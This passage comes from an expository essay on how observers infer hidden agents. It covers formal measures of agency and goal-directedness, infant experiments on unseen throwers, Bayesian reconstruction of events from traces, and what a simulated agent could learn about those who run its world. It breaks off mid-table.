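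Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer if the agent notices every relevant change, responds in the best way and breaks ties consistently, and if the experimenter can alter every mechanism. These are strong assumptions. A real mouse that hasn't yet noticed that the cheese has moved, for example, violates the first and will look just like the clockwork one.

The observer can sometimes learn from changes it didn't make. If the cheese moves to the left for unrelated reasons, and the mouse soon starts going left, the observer has learned almost as much as it would from an experiment. But a natural change can replace an intervention only if the observer has reason to think that it affected the mouse solely through the consequences of the mouse's choices. If the floor tilted to the left, for example, the cheese and a clockwork mouse might both have slid that way.

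This definition is stricter than Dennett's about thermostats. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat a trained program with a frozen policy the same way. The finished program generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

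An observer who finds a well-adapted device might therefore look for its maker, though a process can also adapt things to their consequences without anyone planning the result. Natural selection, for example, appears to pass the same test, since a colder climate would have produced animals with thicker fur.

### How goal-directed is it?

The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming it pursues some goal than by guessing at random.

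The supposed agent need not be perfect. For each level of success that it might achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, since this assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. They then use the level that predicts the real choices best. For a single choice, the score is the average of

log(probability of the choice under the goal model) − log(1 / number of options).

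In one example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting goal model gives this choice the same 80% probability, so its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 per choice is weak evidence, but it adds up to odds of about 7 to 1 after ten typical choices and about 15,000 to 1 after fifty. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because going the wrong way every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Since the score only compares a goal-directed policy with a random one, a clockwork mouse that turned towards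 the smell of cheese could also get the maximum score.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent crosses from one top corner to the other. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies would succeed by chance. But when they searched for whichever goal best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares.

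One of their theorems shows that if an agent can affect its real goal only through certain intermediate events, it will look at least as goal-directed towards those events as towards the goal. For example, an agent with plans for next week must also appear to have plans for tomorrow. If those intermediate events happen in an observer's world, the observer could therefore detect that an outside agent is steering them without knowing what the agent wants them for.

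The score depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its goal can be defined as doing exactly that, so the observer has to judge the system by its effects rather than its actions. If the observer overlooks the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires being able to try different policies in the environment, so past observations alone are not enough.

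### Several agents that behave like one

An unseen agent might also be a group. A family could be taking turns at the dimmer, or a team of engineers could be maintaining a simulated world. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends the causal approach to such cases. It counts a group as a collective agent if treating the group's joint actions as those of one rational agent predicts what the group does, including after interventions.

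A researcher can test whether a group can be treated as one agent by comparing a detailed model of its members with a simpler model containing a single agent. The simple model is valid, meaning that it doesn't misrepresent the group, if two procedures always give the same probabilities. In one, the researcher changes something in the detailed model and then summarises the result. In the other, the researcher makes the corresponding change directly in the simple model.

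Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common two-part design for learning programs. The "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the "actor" chooses the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only at accurate predictions and the actor only at high ratings, so neither aims to maximise the reward, though the program as a whole seems to. They prove that treating the pair as a single agent maximising the reward is a valid simplification.

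A weak enough definition would count everything as an agent, since any behaviour is optimal for something indifferent to all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' policies respond to anything.

They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffered from the world's total. The researchers made individual citizens want less pollution, as a tax might, and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels. They used the levels from before the change as a baseline.

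The model worked very well when countries used a voting system in which people pay for the effect of their vote on others, with a total error of 0.062 compared with 1.254 for the baseline. With median voting, where the middle preference wins, the model's error was 0.142 and the baseline's was 1.248. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 5.077 compared with 4.645.

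This agrees with the intuition that a country whose policy depends on a lottery isn't much of an agent, but the lottery also makes its decisions harder for any model to predict. The model of the countries' preferences had the same mathematical form as the citizens' own, which probably helped in the other two cases. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation is a proof of concept.

Even when an outside observer can successfully model a group as a single agent, the group may contain more than one. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which their algorithm mistakenly assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot with a shared goal to one agent.

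### Is agency a fact about the system?

All these methods require the user to make choices, such as which variables to include and which goals to consider. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency itself is relative to such choices. It starts from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each of these properties, it argues, depends on a "reference frame" chosen by the observer.

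An observer can draw the boundary of a person holding a stick to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system originates its own actions depends on which causes the observer puts in the model. Goals are too easy to find, since we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of staying at 20 degrees. Adaptation is also ambiguous. A program with a fixed response to each input adapts if we count any change in its output, but not if we count only changes in its rule.

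Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system. In their example, a mouse that wants cheese might want this piece or any piece, now or later, to satisfy its hunger or to keep the cheese from other mice. An experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities by offering cream cheese or adding a rival, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

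This seems right about the exact content of goals, but it is less of a problem for deciding whether there is a goal at all. An observer may be sure that a mouse isn't clockwork without being able to tell whether it wants cheese or protein.

Some of their other examples are also less troublesome than they suggest. In one, a mouse lives in a world without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to find cheese as any other. MEG is zero in this case, as they acknowledge. But MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one, and this mouse gives an observer little evidence. In another, two mice must each anticipate what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to calculate.

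Looking inside a system can help show whether it is an agent, though it may not settle the matter. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about things it can't see and acting on those beliefs in the best way for some goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems. In small artificial worlds, they compared policies that were optimal for some reward with random ones. The most telling sign was that optimal policies tended to avoid actions that left them where they were. They also fine-tuned language models with feedback on either all of the text or only one or ten tokens. They treated the sparser feedback as a rough stand-in for a more distant goal, and a classifier could distinguish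 the resulting models by their internal activity, even on a different dataset.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a system's goals can be recognised from its internals, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. But this was one artificial setup, and it tested weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier used activity. Xu and Rivera's evidence is also limited, because a model trained with sparse feedback need not be more goal-directed in any ordinary sense.

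The most direct defence of agency as an objective property comes from Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and because circumstances can hide what a system is capable of, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. They propose that an agent must at least be able to change its own rules for processing information as a result of its past activity. This excludes systems that merely react and systems that have a memory but process information by fixed rules.

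Kagan and colleagues object that the frame-dependent view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". This describes the view accurately but doesn't refute it. Their own classification also appears to depend on how the system is described. They list on/off thermostats as purely reactive but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, as systems with memory.

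A better reply is that whether something is an agent can depend on the frame and still be a fact within that frame. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the choice of variables, and illustrate this with a thermometer. If a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of the readings, their algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision aimed at accuracy. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself gets that label. If it leaves out accuracy instead, the blueprint becomes a decision aimed at producing that kind of thermometer. Although the labels differ, all three models give the same result for what would happen if somebody changed the temperature scale. Similarly, people with different frames may disagree about whether to call the mouse an agent, but whether it turns left after the cheese moves doesn't depend on the frame.

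The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one reference frame to another, but nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave even the formal definition of a frame to future work, though they suggest that we could choose between frames by how well they predict and explain. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear. In practice, then, the papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

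### When only the effects are visible

Deciding whether to treat a system as an agent is hardest when the observer can't see the system at all. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs the observer can record. An observer that finds a block back on its old square every morning doesn't know what moved the block, what that cause could sense, or what else the cause could have done.

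These gaps can greatly change the probability of an agent. In the example of the eight moves, that probability was above 0.999 if each move was a response to a new context, but 0.82 if the context was always the same. An observer that can't tell what the cause was responding to doesn't know which calculation applies. The probability also depends on the number of options: if the cause could do only two things instead of four, the device mixture would give eight moves in new contexts a probability of 1/256, and the probability of an agent would be about 0.88.

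The causal method can detect an agent but put it in the wrong place. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out the variable for the real decision, their algorithm will label the visible effects of that decision as decisions. An observer with no variable for the hidden mover could therefore conclude that the block is an agent that prefers its old square. The observer can check this by replacing the block with a shoe. If the shoe also turns up on that square, the goal probably doesn't belong to the block.

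Being unable to trace a cause is also not enough reason to infer an agent. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that physicists can replace any "free" agent in their theories with a statement about what happens under given conditions. For example, a hand pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind pushing air down a mountainside. In this account, the agent is the system whose physical links the description leaves out. An observer who can't see a cause has to leave out most of its links, so by this standard almost any unseen cause would count as an agent.

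Interventions are more informative. In the earlier calculation, the block had returned twice, and the observer put the probability of a hidden agent at just under 7% because a sloping floor explained the returns better. Suppose the observer now leaves the block downhill from its usual square. The probability that the block returns is 60% if there is an agent, but only 2% if the cause is a slope or random drift. If the block returns, the probability of an agent rises to about 68%, and a second such return raises it to about 98%.

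A shallow dip at that square would also bring the block back from every side, and that calculation left dips out. To rule them out, the observer has to change what returning the block achieves. If the block holds down a switch that keeps a door open, for example, the observer could move the switch to another square and wait. If the block starts turning up there instead, neither a slope nor a dip explains it, and the observer has also learned something about what the agent wants.

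If the block keeps going back to the old square, the result is harder to interpret. The cause may be a dip, or an agent that hasn't noticed the change, doesn't care about the door, or prefers not to reveal itself. If an agent moved the block once and then left for good, it can't respond to the experiment, and the observer can study only what it left behind.

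## Experiments on inferring agents from their traces

Someone who sees a shoe fly over the garden fence will usually conclude that a person threw it. The thrower is out of sight, so the shoe's flight may be the only evidence. Psychologists have studied how early in life people make such inferences, what kinds of effect prompt them and how often they are wrong. Engineers have built machines that infer unseen things from traces or from people's behaviour, though most rely on a concept of an agent that their designers supplied.

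### The hand behind the beanbag

Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. The researchers repeat an event until the infant starts to lose interest, then change something. Infants tend to look longer at an outcome they didn't expect, but they also look longer at anything new, so these experiments depend heavily on their controls.

Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, tested infants of 10 and 12 months with a version of the flying shoe. Each infant first handled a red beanbag or saw it lying still, which suggested that it couldn't move by itself. A hidden experimenter then repeatedly threw the beanbag over a low wall and onto a stage, always from the same side. In the test, the beanbag landed as before, and then a human hand came in from either that side or the opposite one. An infant who had inferred a thrower should be more surprised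 by a hand from the opposite side, because its owner couldn't have thrown the beanbag.

| What flew in | What appeared next | Infants | Looking time, opposite side | Looking time, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanbag | Hand | 20, aged 12 months | 8.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Beanbag | Toy train | 20, aged 12 months | 7.7 s | 7.6 s |
| Furry puppet | Hand | 16, aged 12 months | 12.1 s | 14.5 s |
| Beanbag | Hand | 40, aged 10 months | 10.5 s | 8.4 s |

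The difference was statistically significant at both ages for the beanbag and the hand, but not for the train or the puppet. The train result makes it unlikely that infants simply expected everything to come from one side. The puppet had legs and googly eyes, and the infants had watched it hop across the stage, apparently unaided, so its flight could be explained without a thrower. The 10-month-olds who had only looked at the beanbag did as well as those who had handled it, so the infants probably hadn't just learned to associate it with hands.

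However, the infants saw the hand only after the beanbag had landed. They might have thought of a thrower only when they saw it, and then found one position more sensible than the other. As evidence that the infants had already expected somebody, Saxe and colleagues note that the first sight of a hand increased looking by 11.8 seconds after the puppet's flights, but by only 6.8 seconds after the beanbag's. This evidence is weak because infants had watched the puppet about twice as long as the beanbag from the start and may simply have been more alert.

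Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, improved the design by showing every infant a hand and an inert object together. Twenty infants aged nine and a half months watched beanbags fly out from behind two screens. The screens then dropped to reveal a motionless hand behind one and a toy train behind the other, and rose again before the next throw. Infants looked for 8.3 seconds when the beanbag came from the train's side and 5.7 seconds when it came from the hand's. Another 20 infants saw a puppet in place of the hand, and looked for 7.2 seconds when the beanbag came from the train's side and 5.1 seconds when it came from the puppet's. The puppet had no arms and was about the size of the beanbag, so the infants were probably relying on something broader than the knowledge that hands throw things.

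In the last experiment, infants saw the effect first and had to infer its cause. A beanbag flew out of one of two boxes, and then both boxes opened to show a hand in one and a coloured block in the other. Twelve of 16 ten-month-olds and 12 of 16 seven-month-olds looked longer when the hand was in the box the beanbag hadn't come from. But the younger infants hadn't lost interest during the repeated throws, and the difference appeared only in those who saw the hand in the wrong box first. Saxe and colleagues say this result needs replicating. Later summaries, such as *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022), date the ability to between 7 and 10 months, but the evidence for the lower age is much weaker.

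Slightly older children use an inferred agent to interpret other parts of a scene. In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) showed toddlers a block that slid behind a screen towards a base wired to a toy aeroplane. The aeroplane then either spun or stayed still, and the researchers removed the screen to show whether the block had touched the base. If the block had entered from offstage already moving, toddlers looked longer when the aeroplane spun without contact or stayed still despite contact. They showed no such pattern if they had seen the block start moving by itself.

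To check that an inferred agent explained the difference, the researchers repeated the experiment and revealed a hand behind the barrier at the side of the stage. Toddlers looked at the hand for 17.6 seconds if the block had started moving by itself in view, but only 10.0 seconds if it had come from behind that barrier, which suggests they expected a person only in the second case. The researchers had arranged the block's motion in both cases, so there was always an unseen agent. The toddlers seem to have inferred one when a person had an ordinary place to hide, but not when the block broke the usual rules of motion in front of them.

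### Order, patterns and replies

An agent can also leave evidence in how things are arranged. Newman and colleagues (2010) showed infants events in which either an agent or an inanimate object seemed to have produced an orderly result, such as neatly stacked blocks, or a disorderly one. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) reports that 12-month-olds looked longer when a non-agent seemed to have created order, but 7-month-olds didn't. When the result was disorderly, the cause made no difference. In a further experiment, infants who had repeatedly seen a non-agent create order still found this more surprising than an unfamiliar agent doing the same. Yale Scientific describes a related experiment by Newman with children aged four to six.

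Lili Ma and Fei Xu (2013) studied how infants respond to ordered and random sequences. Bower describes Ma's conference presentation of the work in *Babies see human hand behind ordered events*. Infants aged 9 to 10 months first saw that both a person's hand and a mechanical claw could pick up red and yellow balls and drop them into a container. They then watched nine balls roll down a chute one at a time, without seeing what had put them there. Sometimes the colours formed a regular pattern, such as two yellow and one red, three times over, and sometimes they were random. After each sequence, the researchers removed a barrier to show either the hand or the claw. Infants looked much longer at the claw than at the hand after regular patterns. After random ones they looked slightly longer at the hand, but the difference was too small to suggest a strong expectation.

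Newman's and Ma's results are similarly lopsided, in that order suggested an agent but disorder suggested little. Bayes' rule gives a reason why a sensible observer might behave this way. Nine balls of two colours can form 512 sequences, and a random device produces each with a probability of 1/512. Suppose that a person picks balls at random half the time, and otherwise chooses one of 16 simple patterns. The probability that the person produces any particular simple pattern is

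1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1/512 = 0.032,

which is 16.5 times as high as for the device. For any sequence without a simple pattern, the person's probability is half the device's. Seeing a pattern is therefore strong evidence for a person, but seeing no pattern is only weak evidence against one, because people can also be messy.

In the calculation, the alternative to a person is a random process. But many processes without goals are highly regular, and a machine with a three-step cycle would reliably drop two yellow balls and one red. The infants apparently assumed that a claw wouldn't do this, whereas an observer that had grown up among machines might have looked longer at the hand.

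There is also some doubt about how readily older infants draw conclusions from a biased sample. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* measured pupil size, which tends to increase with surprise, while 18-month-olds watched non-human agents take samples. The infants' pupils didn't respond differently to the sampling actions that the experimenters expected to surprise them. The paper suggests that the infants may not have thought non-human agents preferred certain items, though it also considers other explanations.

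Replies are a third kind of evidence. Beier and Carey (2013) recount that 12-month-olds will follow the "gaze" of a faceless object if it has beeped and flashed in response to their sounds and movements. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors*, asked whether the content of a reply matters as well as its timing. Infants watched two unfamiliar objects take turns producing three-sound sequences. In one group, the second object copied the first exactly, answering A–B–C with A–B–C. In another, the reply was partly new, such as A–D–E. In the third, the reply was unrelated to what came before.

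One of the objects then turned towards one of two things beside it. If infants took the object for an agent, they should look where it was facing. Of the 144 infants, only those who had heard the partly predictable replies looked reliably more at the thing it faced than at the other. Their score for looking at that thing, adjusted for how much they had looked beforehand, was 0.060, compared with 0.013 after identical replies and 0.023 after random ones.

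Tauzin and Gergely reason that agents who cooperate have to adjust to each other, whereas exact copying and random behaviour achieve nothing. An observer might also use this cue because copying and randomness have simple explanations. An echo returns A–B–C for A–B–C, and two unrelated sources of noise produce unrelated sounds. Replies that depend on the last message and still add something to it are harder to explain so simply, but a short program could produce them too, for instance by repeating the first sound and choosing the next two from a list.

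### Bad outcomes and false alarms

Hamlin and Baron asked whether infants infer an agent more readily from bad outcomes than from good ones. They showed 40 six-month-olds a toy horse that struggled to open a box with a toy inside. Half the infants saw a mechanical claw help lift the lid, and the other half saw it slam the lid shut.

The researchers then used a standard test of whether infants attribute goals. The claw repeatedly grasped one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The toys then swapped places, and the claw reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants who think that the claw wants a particular toy should be more surprised when it reaches for the other one. After the claw had shut the box, infants looked for 4.95 seconds when it changed toys and 3.99 seconds when it changed only its path, and 16 of 20 looked longer at the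 change of toy. After the claw had helped, they looked for 3.91 seconds when it changed toys and 4.33 seconds when it changed only its path, and 9 of 20 looked longer at the change of toy.

A control experiment tested whether infants had just reacted to the slamming lid. Another 40 infants saw the same actions with a third claw in place of the horse, so there was no obvious victim. These infants didn't distinguish between a change of toy and a change of path, whether the claw had opened or shut the box.

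The evidence for a negativity bias is weaker than these results suggest. Hamlin and Baron report that they began with 16 infants in each group and added four more after a preliminary analysis found a significant effect in one condition and a marginal difference between conditions. Adding participants after such a result makes a false positive more likely. The claim of a bias also depends on a difference between the two experiments, which was only marginal when they compared them directly (p = 0.09).

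Their interpretation assumes that six-month-olds care whether someone helps or hinders. In 2025 ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, reported a large attempt to replicate an earlier experiment in which infants had preferred a helpful character to an obstructive one. In the new study, infants chose the helper only about half the time. This result makes the proposed mechanism less likely, although the study didn't test whether infants see agency in claws.

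If infants have the bias, it probably doesn't come from their own experience, since agents mostly feed, change and comfort babies. Hamlin and Baron also describe experiments in which adults guessed whether a computer or a human had produced the outcome of a game. Even when they knew all outcomes were equally likely, they tended to attribute bad ones to another agent and good or neutral ones to chance.

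A popular explanation is that it costs more to miss an agent than to imagine one. Somebody who mistakes a garden hose for a snake might ruin the lawn, whereas somebody who mistakes a snake for a hose might die. Let p be the probability that an agent is present, M the cost of ignoring a real one and F the cost of reacting to nothing. Reacting is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

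If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for reacting is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that reacts when the probability is just above this will be wrong almost 99% of the time, but reacting is still the better choice.

Whether over-attribution is better depends on how common agents are, although Hamlin and Baron write that it is "seemingly always better". Suppose that grass rustles 1,000 times and a predator causes five of these rustles. If each missed predator does 100 units of harm and each needless flight does one, ignoring every rustle does 500 units of harm, while fleeing every time does 995.

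The calculation also concerns actions, not beliefs. Someone can think there is a 2% chance that the hose is a snake and still jump back. Natural selection could have given animals low thresholds for fleeing without making them think that agents are common. Some biologists go further and argue that a reflex triggered by certain shapes or sounds would work better than a special mechanism for detecting agents, because stopping to consider the cause of a noise would waste time.

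*Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* offers another explanation, that agents may be easier to think of. An observer who can't imagine what mechanism made a lamp flicker can still imagine that somebody wanted it to. "Somebody wanted it to" is short but incomplete, because it could account for almost anything the lamp did. A fair comparison would also count the bits needed to say who wanted what and how they made it happen.

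Several scholars have used over-detection to explain religion. On this view, people who readily imagine an animal behind a snapping twig will also imagine a god behind thunder. The explanation sometimes includes infants, and Ma told the conference that adults in many cultures infer gods from regularities in nature. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner consider over-detection a foundation for belief in God but not a sufficient one, because believers also have to imagine what a god thinks and wants.

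Direct tests have mostly failed to support the idea that people detect agents too readily because of predators. If the idea were right, fear should increase false detections, but David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk (2019) made volunteers feel threatened in a series of experiments and found no convincing increase. Using self-report questionnaires, Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan (2013) found that people's tendency to see human qualities in non-human things was related to belief in the paranormal but not to belief in God. Their study was correlational, so it can't establish what causes belief. Still, these results together give little reason to think that religious belief grew out of oversensitivity to signs of predators.

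### Reconstructing an event from what it left behind

Adults can often infer much more than an agent's presence. Crumbs on one side of a kitchen may suggest which door somebody used and whether they were heading for the fridge. Michael Lopez-Brau, Joseph Kwon and Julian Jara-Ettinger (2022) modelled such judgements as Bayesian event reconstruction, in which an observer imagines the events that might have produced the evidence and weighs them by their probability. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this method and develops a much faster version.

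The method is a form of inverse planning, but the observer doesn't know what the agent's actions were. It therefore starts with one possible goal and a possible starting point, and imagines an agent moving from one to the other. The agent usually takes efficient steps but sometimes makes a mistake. If the imagined path misses the place where the observer found the trace, it counts for nothing. If it passes through that place, it counts for one divided by its length, because an agent on a long path could have left the trace in many other places. The observer repeats this many times and takes the average:

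P(trace given goal) = average of (1/path length if the path crosses the trace, otherwise 0).

It does the same for every other goal, multiplies each result by the goal's prior, and rescales the results to sum to one.

For example, suppose there is a single crumb on the floor of a room with 49 squares, one door and three possible goals, which are a fridge, a sink and a bookcase. All sensible paths to the fridge cross the crumb's square and are 5 squares long, so the fridge scores 1/5, or 0.2. Half of the paths to the sink cross it, and these are 10 squares long, which gives 0.05. Only 2% of the paths to the bookcase cross it, and these are 8 squares long, which gives 0.0025. If the three goals have equal priors, the probability that the person was going to the fridge is 79%, compared with 20% for the sink and 1% for the bookcase.

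These figures assume that there was a person. An observer who isn't sure of this has to compare that hypothesis with others, such as a draught that was equally likely to blow the crumb onto any square. The average of the three scores is about 0.084, and the draught's score is 1/49, or about 0.020. The crumb's position therefore favours a person by only about 4 to 1, which makes it much weaker evidence of whether there was a visitor than of where a visitor was going. An observer who started with odds of 9 to 1 for the draught would now give a 31% probability to there having been a person.

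Simulating paths forwards is very wasteful, because most of them miss the trace. Chandra and colleagues note that Lopez-Brau and colleagues needed more than 300,000 paths per goal, even in a seven-by-seven grid with only two entrances. Chandra and colleagues borrowed a solution from computer graphics. Programs that draw realistic scenes can follow rays of light backwards from the camera, because most rays that leave a lamp never reach it. Their method similarly starts at the observed position and simulates one path back into the past and another on towards the goal. It extends the past path through likely earlier positions, stops it at random and adjusts the weights so that this doesn't bias the answer. The method often needs only about 10 paths per goal.

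They compared its answers with the judgements of 200 people in three kinds of task. In the simplest, people saw where an agent was in a grid and judged which of three gems it wanted. In the next, locked doors separated the agent from the gems, so an agent standing beside a green key might want the blue gem behind the green door. The last task is the closest to inferring an unseen agent. A fire alarm had made someone leave while spelling a word with six lettered blocks. People saw only the blocks and judged which word that person had intended and which blocks that person had touched.

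The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three tasks, but ten paths weren't always enough. Chandra and colleagues compared the method's answers from ten paths with its answers from 1,000, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. The difference was at most 0.054 for the gems, between 0.11 and 0.16 for the keys, and 0.36 for the blocks. The older method, also with ten paths, did far worse on the blocks, at 0.985.

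These experiments test how well people identify an agent's goal when they already know from the instructions that there was an agent and what goals it could have had. The model considers each possible goal in turn, which would be impossible if the observer had no idea what an outside agent might want. The model also relies on the observer knowing how the agent moves. An agent that could put crumbs on any square without crossing the room would leave no path to reconstruct.

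### Machines that infer agents from behaviour and traces

Machines can make similar inferences. Chandra and colleagues describe a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) for inferring what a person wants from a single observation of their surroundings. A machine using the method simulates how the person could have brought about this state, and infers that they probably wanted whatever took effort to achieve or preserve. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that somebody has been walking around it. The inference depends heavily on how long the machine assumes the person has been acting. If they arrived a minute ago, the intact vase is weak evidence of what they want. Here too, the designers built in the assumption that a person had been present.

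Self-driving cars need to infer the presence of agents they can't see. A parked van may hide a pedestrian from the car but not from a driver in the next lane. If that driver brakes, the car can treat the braking as evidence of what the driver sees. Engineers call this using "people as sensors".

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pedestrian is about to cross, and that drivers who can see the crossing brake 90% of the time if there is one and 10% if there isn't. One driver's braking multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability to 32%. If a second driver brakes independently, it rises to 81%. If the first driver had not braked, the probability would have fallen to 0.6%. But the second driver may have braked only because the first did, or both may have slowed for a bump in the road. In either case, an observer that treated the two drivers' braking as independent evidence would be much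 too confident.

Masha Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on recordings of real traffic to estimate, from a visible driver's recent motion, which parts of the road ahead of that driver are likely to be occupied. The system then combines the estimates from several drivers into one map. The designers decided which visible objects were drivers and treated their behaviour as evidence, but the map records only whether each patch of the hidden area is occupied or free. The system can therefore avoid a pedestrian without representing the pedestrian as something with goals.

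Some learning programs have come closer to discovering other agents for themselves. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Kamal Ndousse and colleagues (2021) on reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The learners had to navigate hard-to-explore environments alongside experts that already knew how. When the researchers also had them predict what would happen next, the learners came to imitate the experts and reached rewards that were difficult to find alone. In 2022 Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues achieved something similar in complex three-dimensional worlds, where learners could copy an unfamiliar expert's behaviour within a single episode.

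The prediction task probably helped because the experts moved. Walls and floors stay where they are, so the learner has to predict what the moving things will do next to reduce its errors. When those things are goal-seeking experts, information about where they are heading improves the predictions and also helps the learner find rewards. The learner can acquire this information without being given the category "agent".

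But imitation doesn't establish that the learner formed such a category. A learner that followed anything that moved would also reach the reward, and it might follow a ball rolling down a track just as readily. Researchers could test this by moving the reward where the expert could see it but the learner couldn't. A learner that understood the expert as having a goal should expect it to change course at once, whereas one that had only memorised how experts move should expect it to continue along its old route. Researchers could also look inside the network, as Ried and colleagues did with their small learner's hidden variables, for a state that tracks where the expert is going and changes the learner's predictions when altered.

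Kovač and colleagues argue that other agents differ in kind from complicated objects because they have changing moods, knowledge and intentions, and can respond in turn. They built a set of grid worlds to study how artificial agents learn to deal with such partners, for example by following a pointing gesture. The partners in these worlds are scripts that follow rules written by the designers. A learner that treated them as devices would be right about what it was dealing with directly, although the designers, who never appear in the grid, do have goals.

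## What a simulated agent could observe of those who run its world

The designers of a grid world are harder for a learner inside it to detect than a hidden neighbour, because everything the learner observes comes from a program they wrote. If they never intervene after starting the program, and it follows the world's rules exactly, every observation is as probable as it would be in a world with the same rules and starting state that nobody runs. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for Lem's personoids, so longer observation, better instruments or greater intelligence won't change the learner's odds that the designers exist.

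If a computer could calculate everything measurable about how a universe develops, no experiment by that universe's inhabitants could rule out that their measurements are a program's output. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) makes this limit precise by defining simulation. One universe simulates another if somebody can set up a computer in the first that eventually halts with the correct later state of the second in its memory, for every starting state and every later time. The people running the computer may tamper with it along the way, as long as the final answer is correct, and they may use a different program for each moment.

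*The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) concludes that the simulation hypothesis seems useless unless somebody finds a "bug" in reality, or a property that could exist only in a simulation. That standard is too strict, because a property is evidence of a simulation if it is more probable in one than outside one. An observer can therefore learn something if simulators intervene, if their program is imperfect, or if they tend to choose laws and starting states that would be unusual without them.

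### Interventions, imperfections and signs of purpose

An intervention by those who run the world would look like a break in its regularities at a particular place and time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer* that anyone who heard the voice of God from a burning bush would have learned an empirical fact and need to change their beliefs drastically. Such a break could also be explained by an unknown law, a fault in the observer's senses or a powerful agent inside the simulation.

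Some interventions would make a neighbour a less likely explanation. Suppose an agent silently picks a number between 1 and 1,000, and that night the stars spell it out. A neighbour would need some way to read the agent's memory and move stars, and a simulator can already do both. How strongly the agent should then believe in a simulator still depends on its prior.

An imperfect program could unintentionally reveal that a world is simulated. Many video games calculate objects' positions only at separate moments. If a small ball travels three metres between those moments and a wall is one metre thick, a simple program detects a collision only when a calculated position falls inside the wall. That happens on a third of throws, and on the rest the ball passes straight through. An agent that had always lived there would probably mistake this bug for a law of nature. By varying the ball's speed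 and the wall's thickness, the agent could get good evidence that time advances in steps, though this could also be true of a world that nobody runs.

Other imperfections have natural rivals too.

| Shortcut or error | What the observer might see | What else could explain it |
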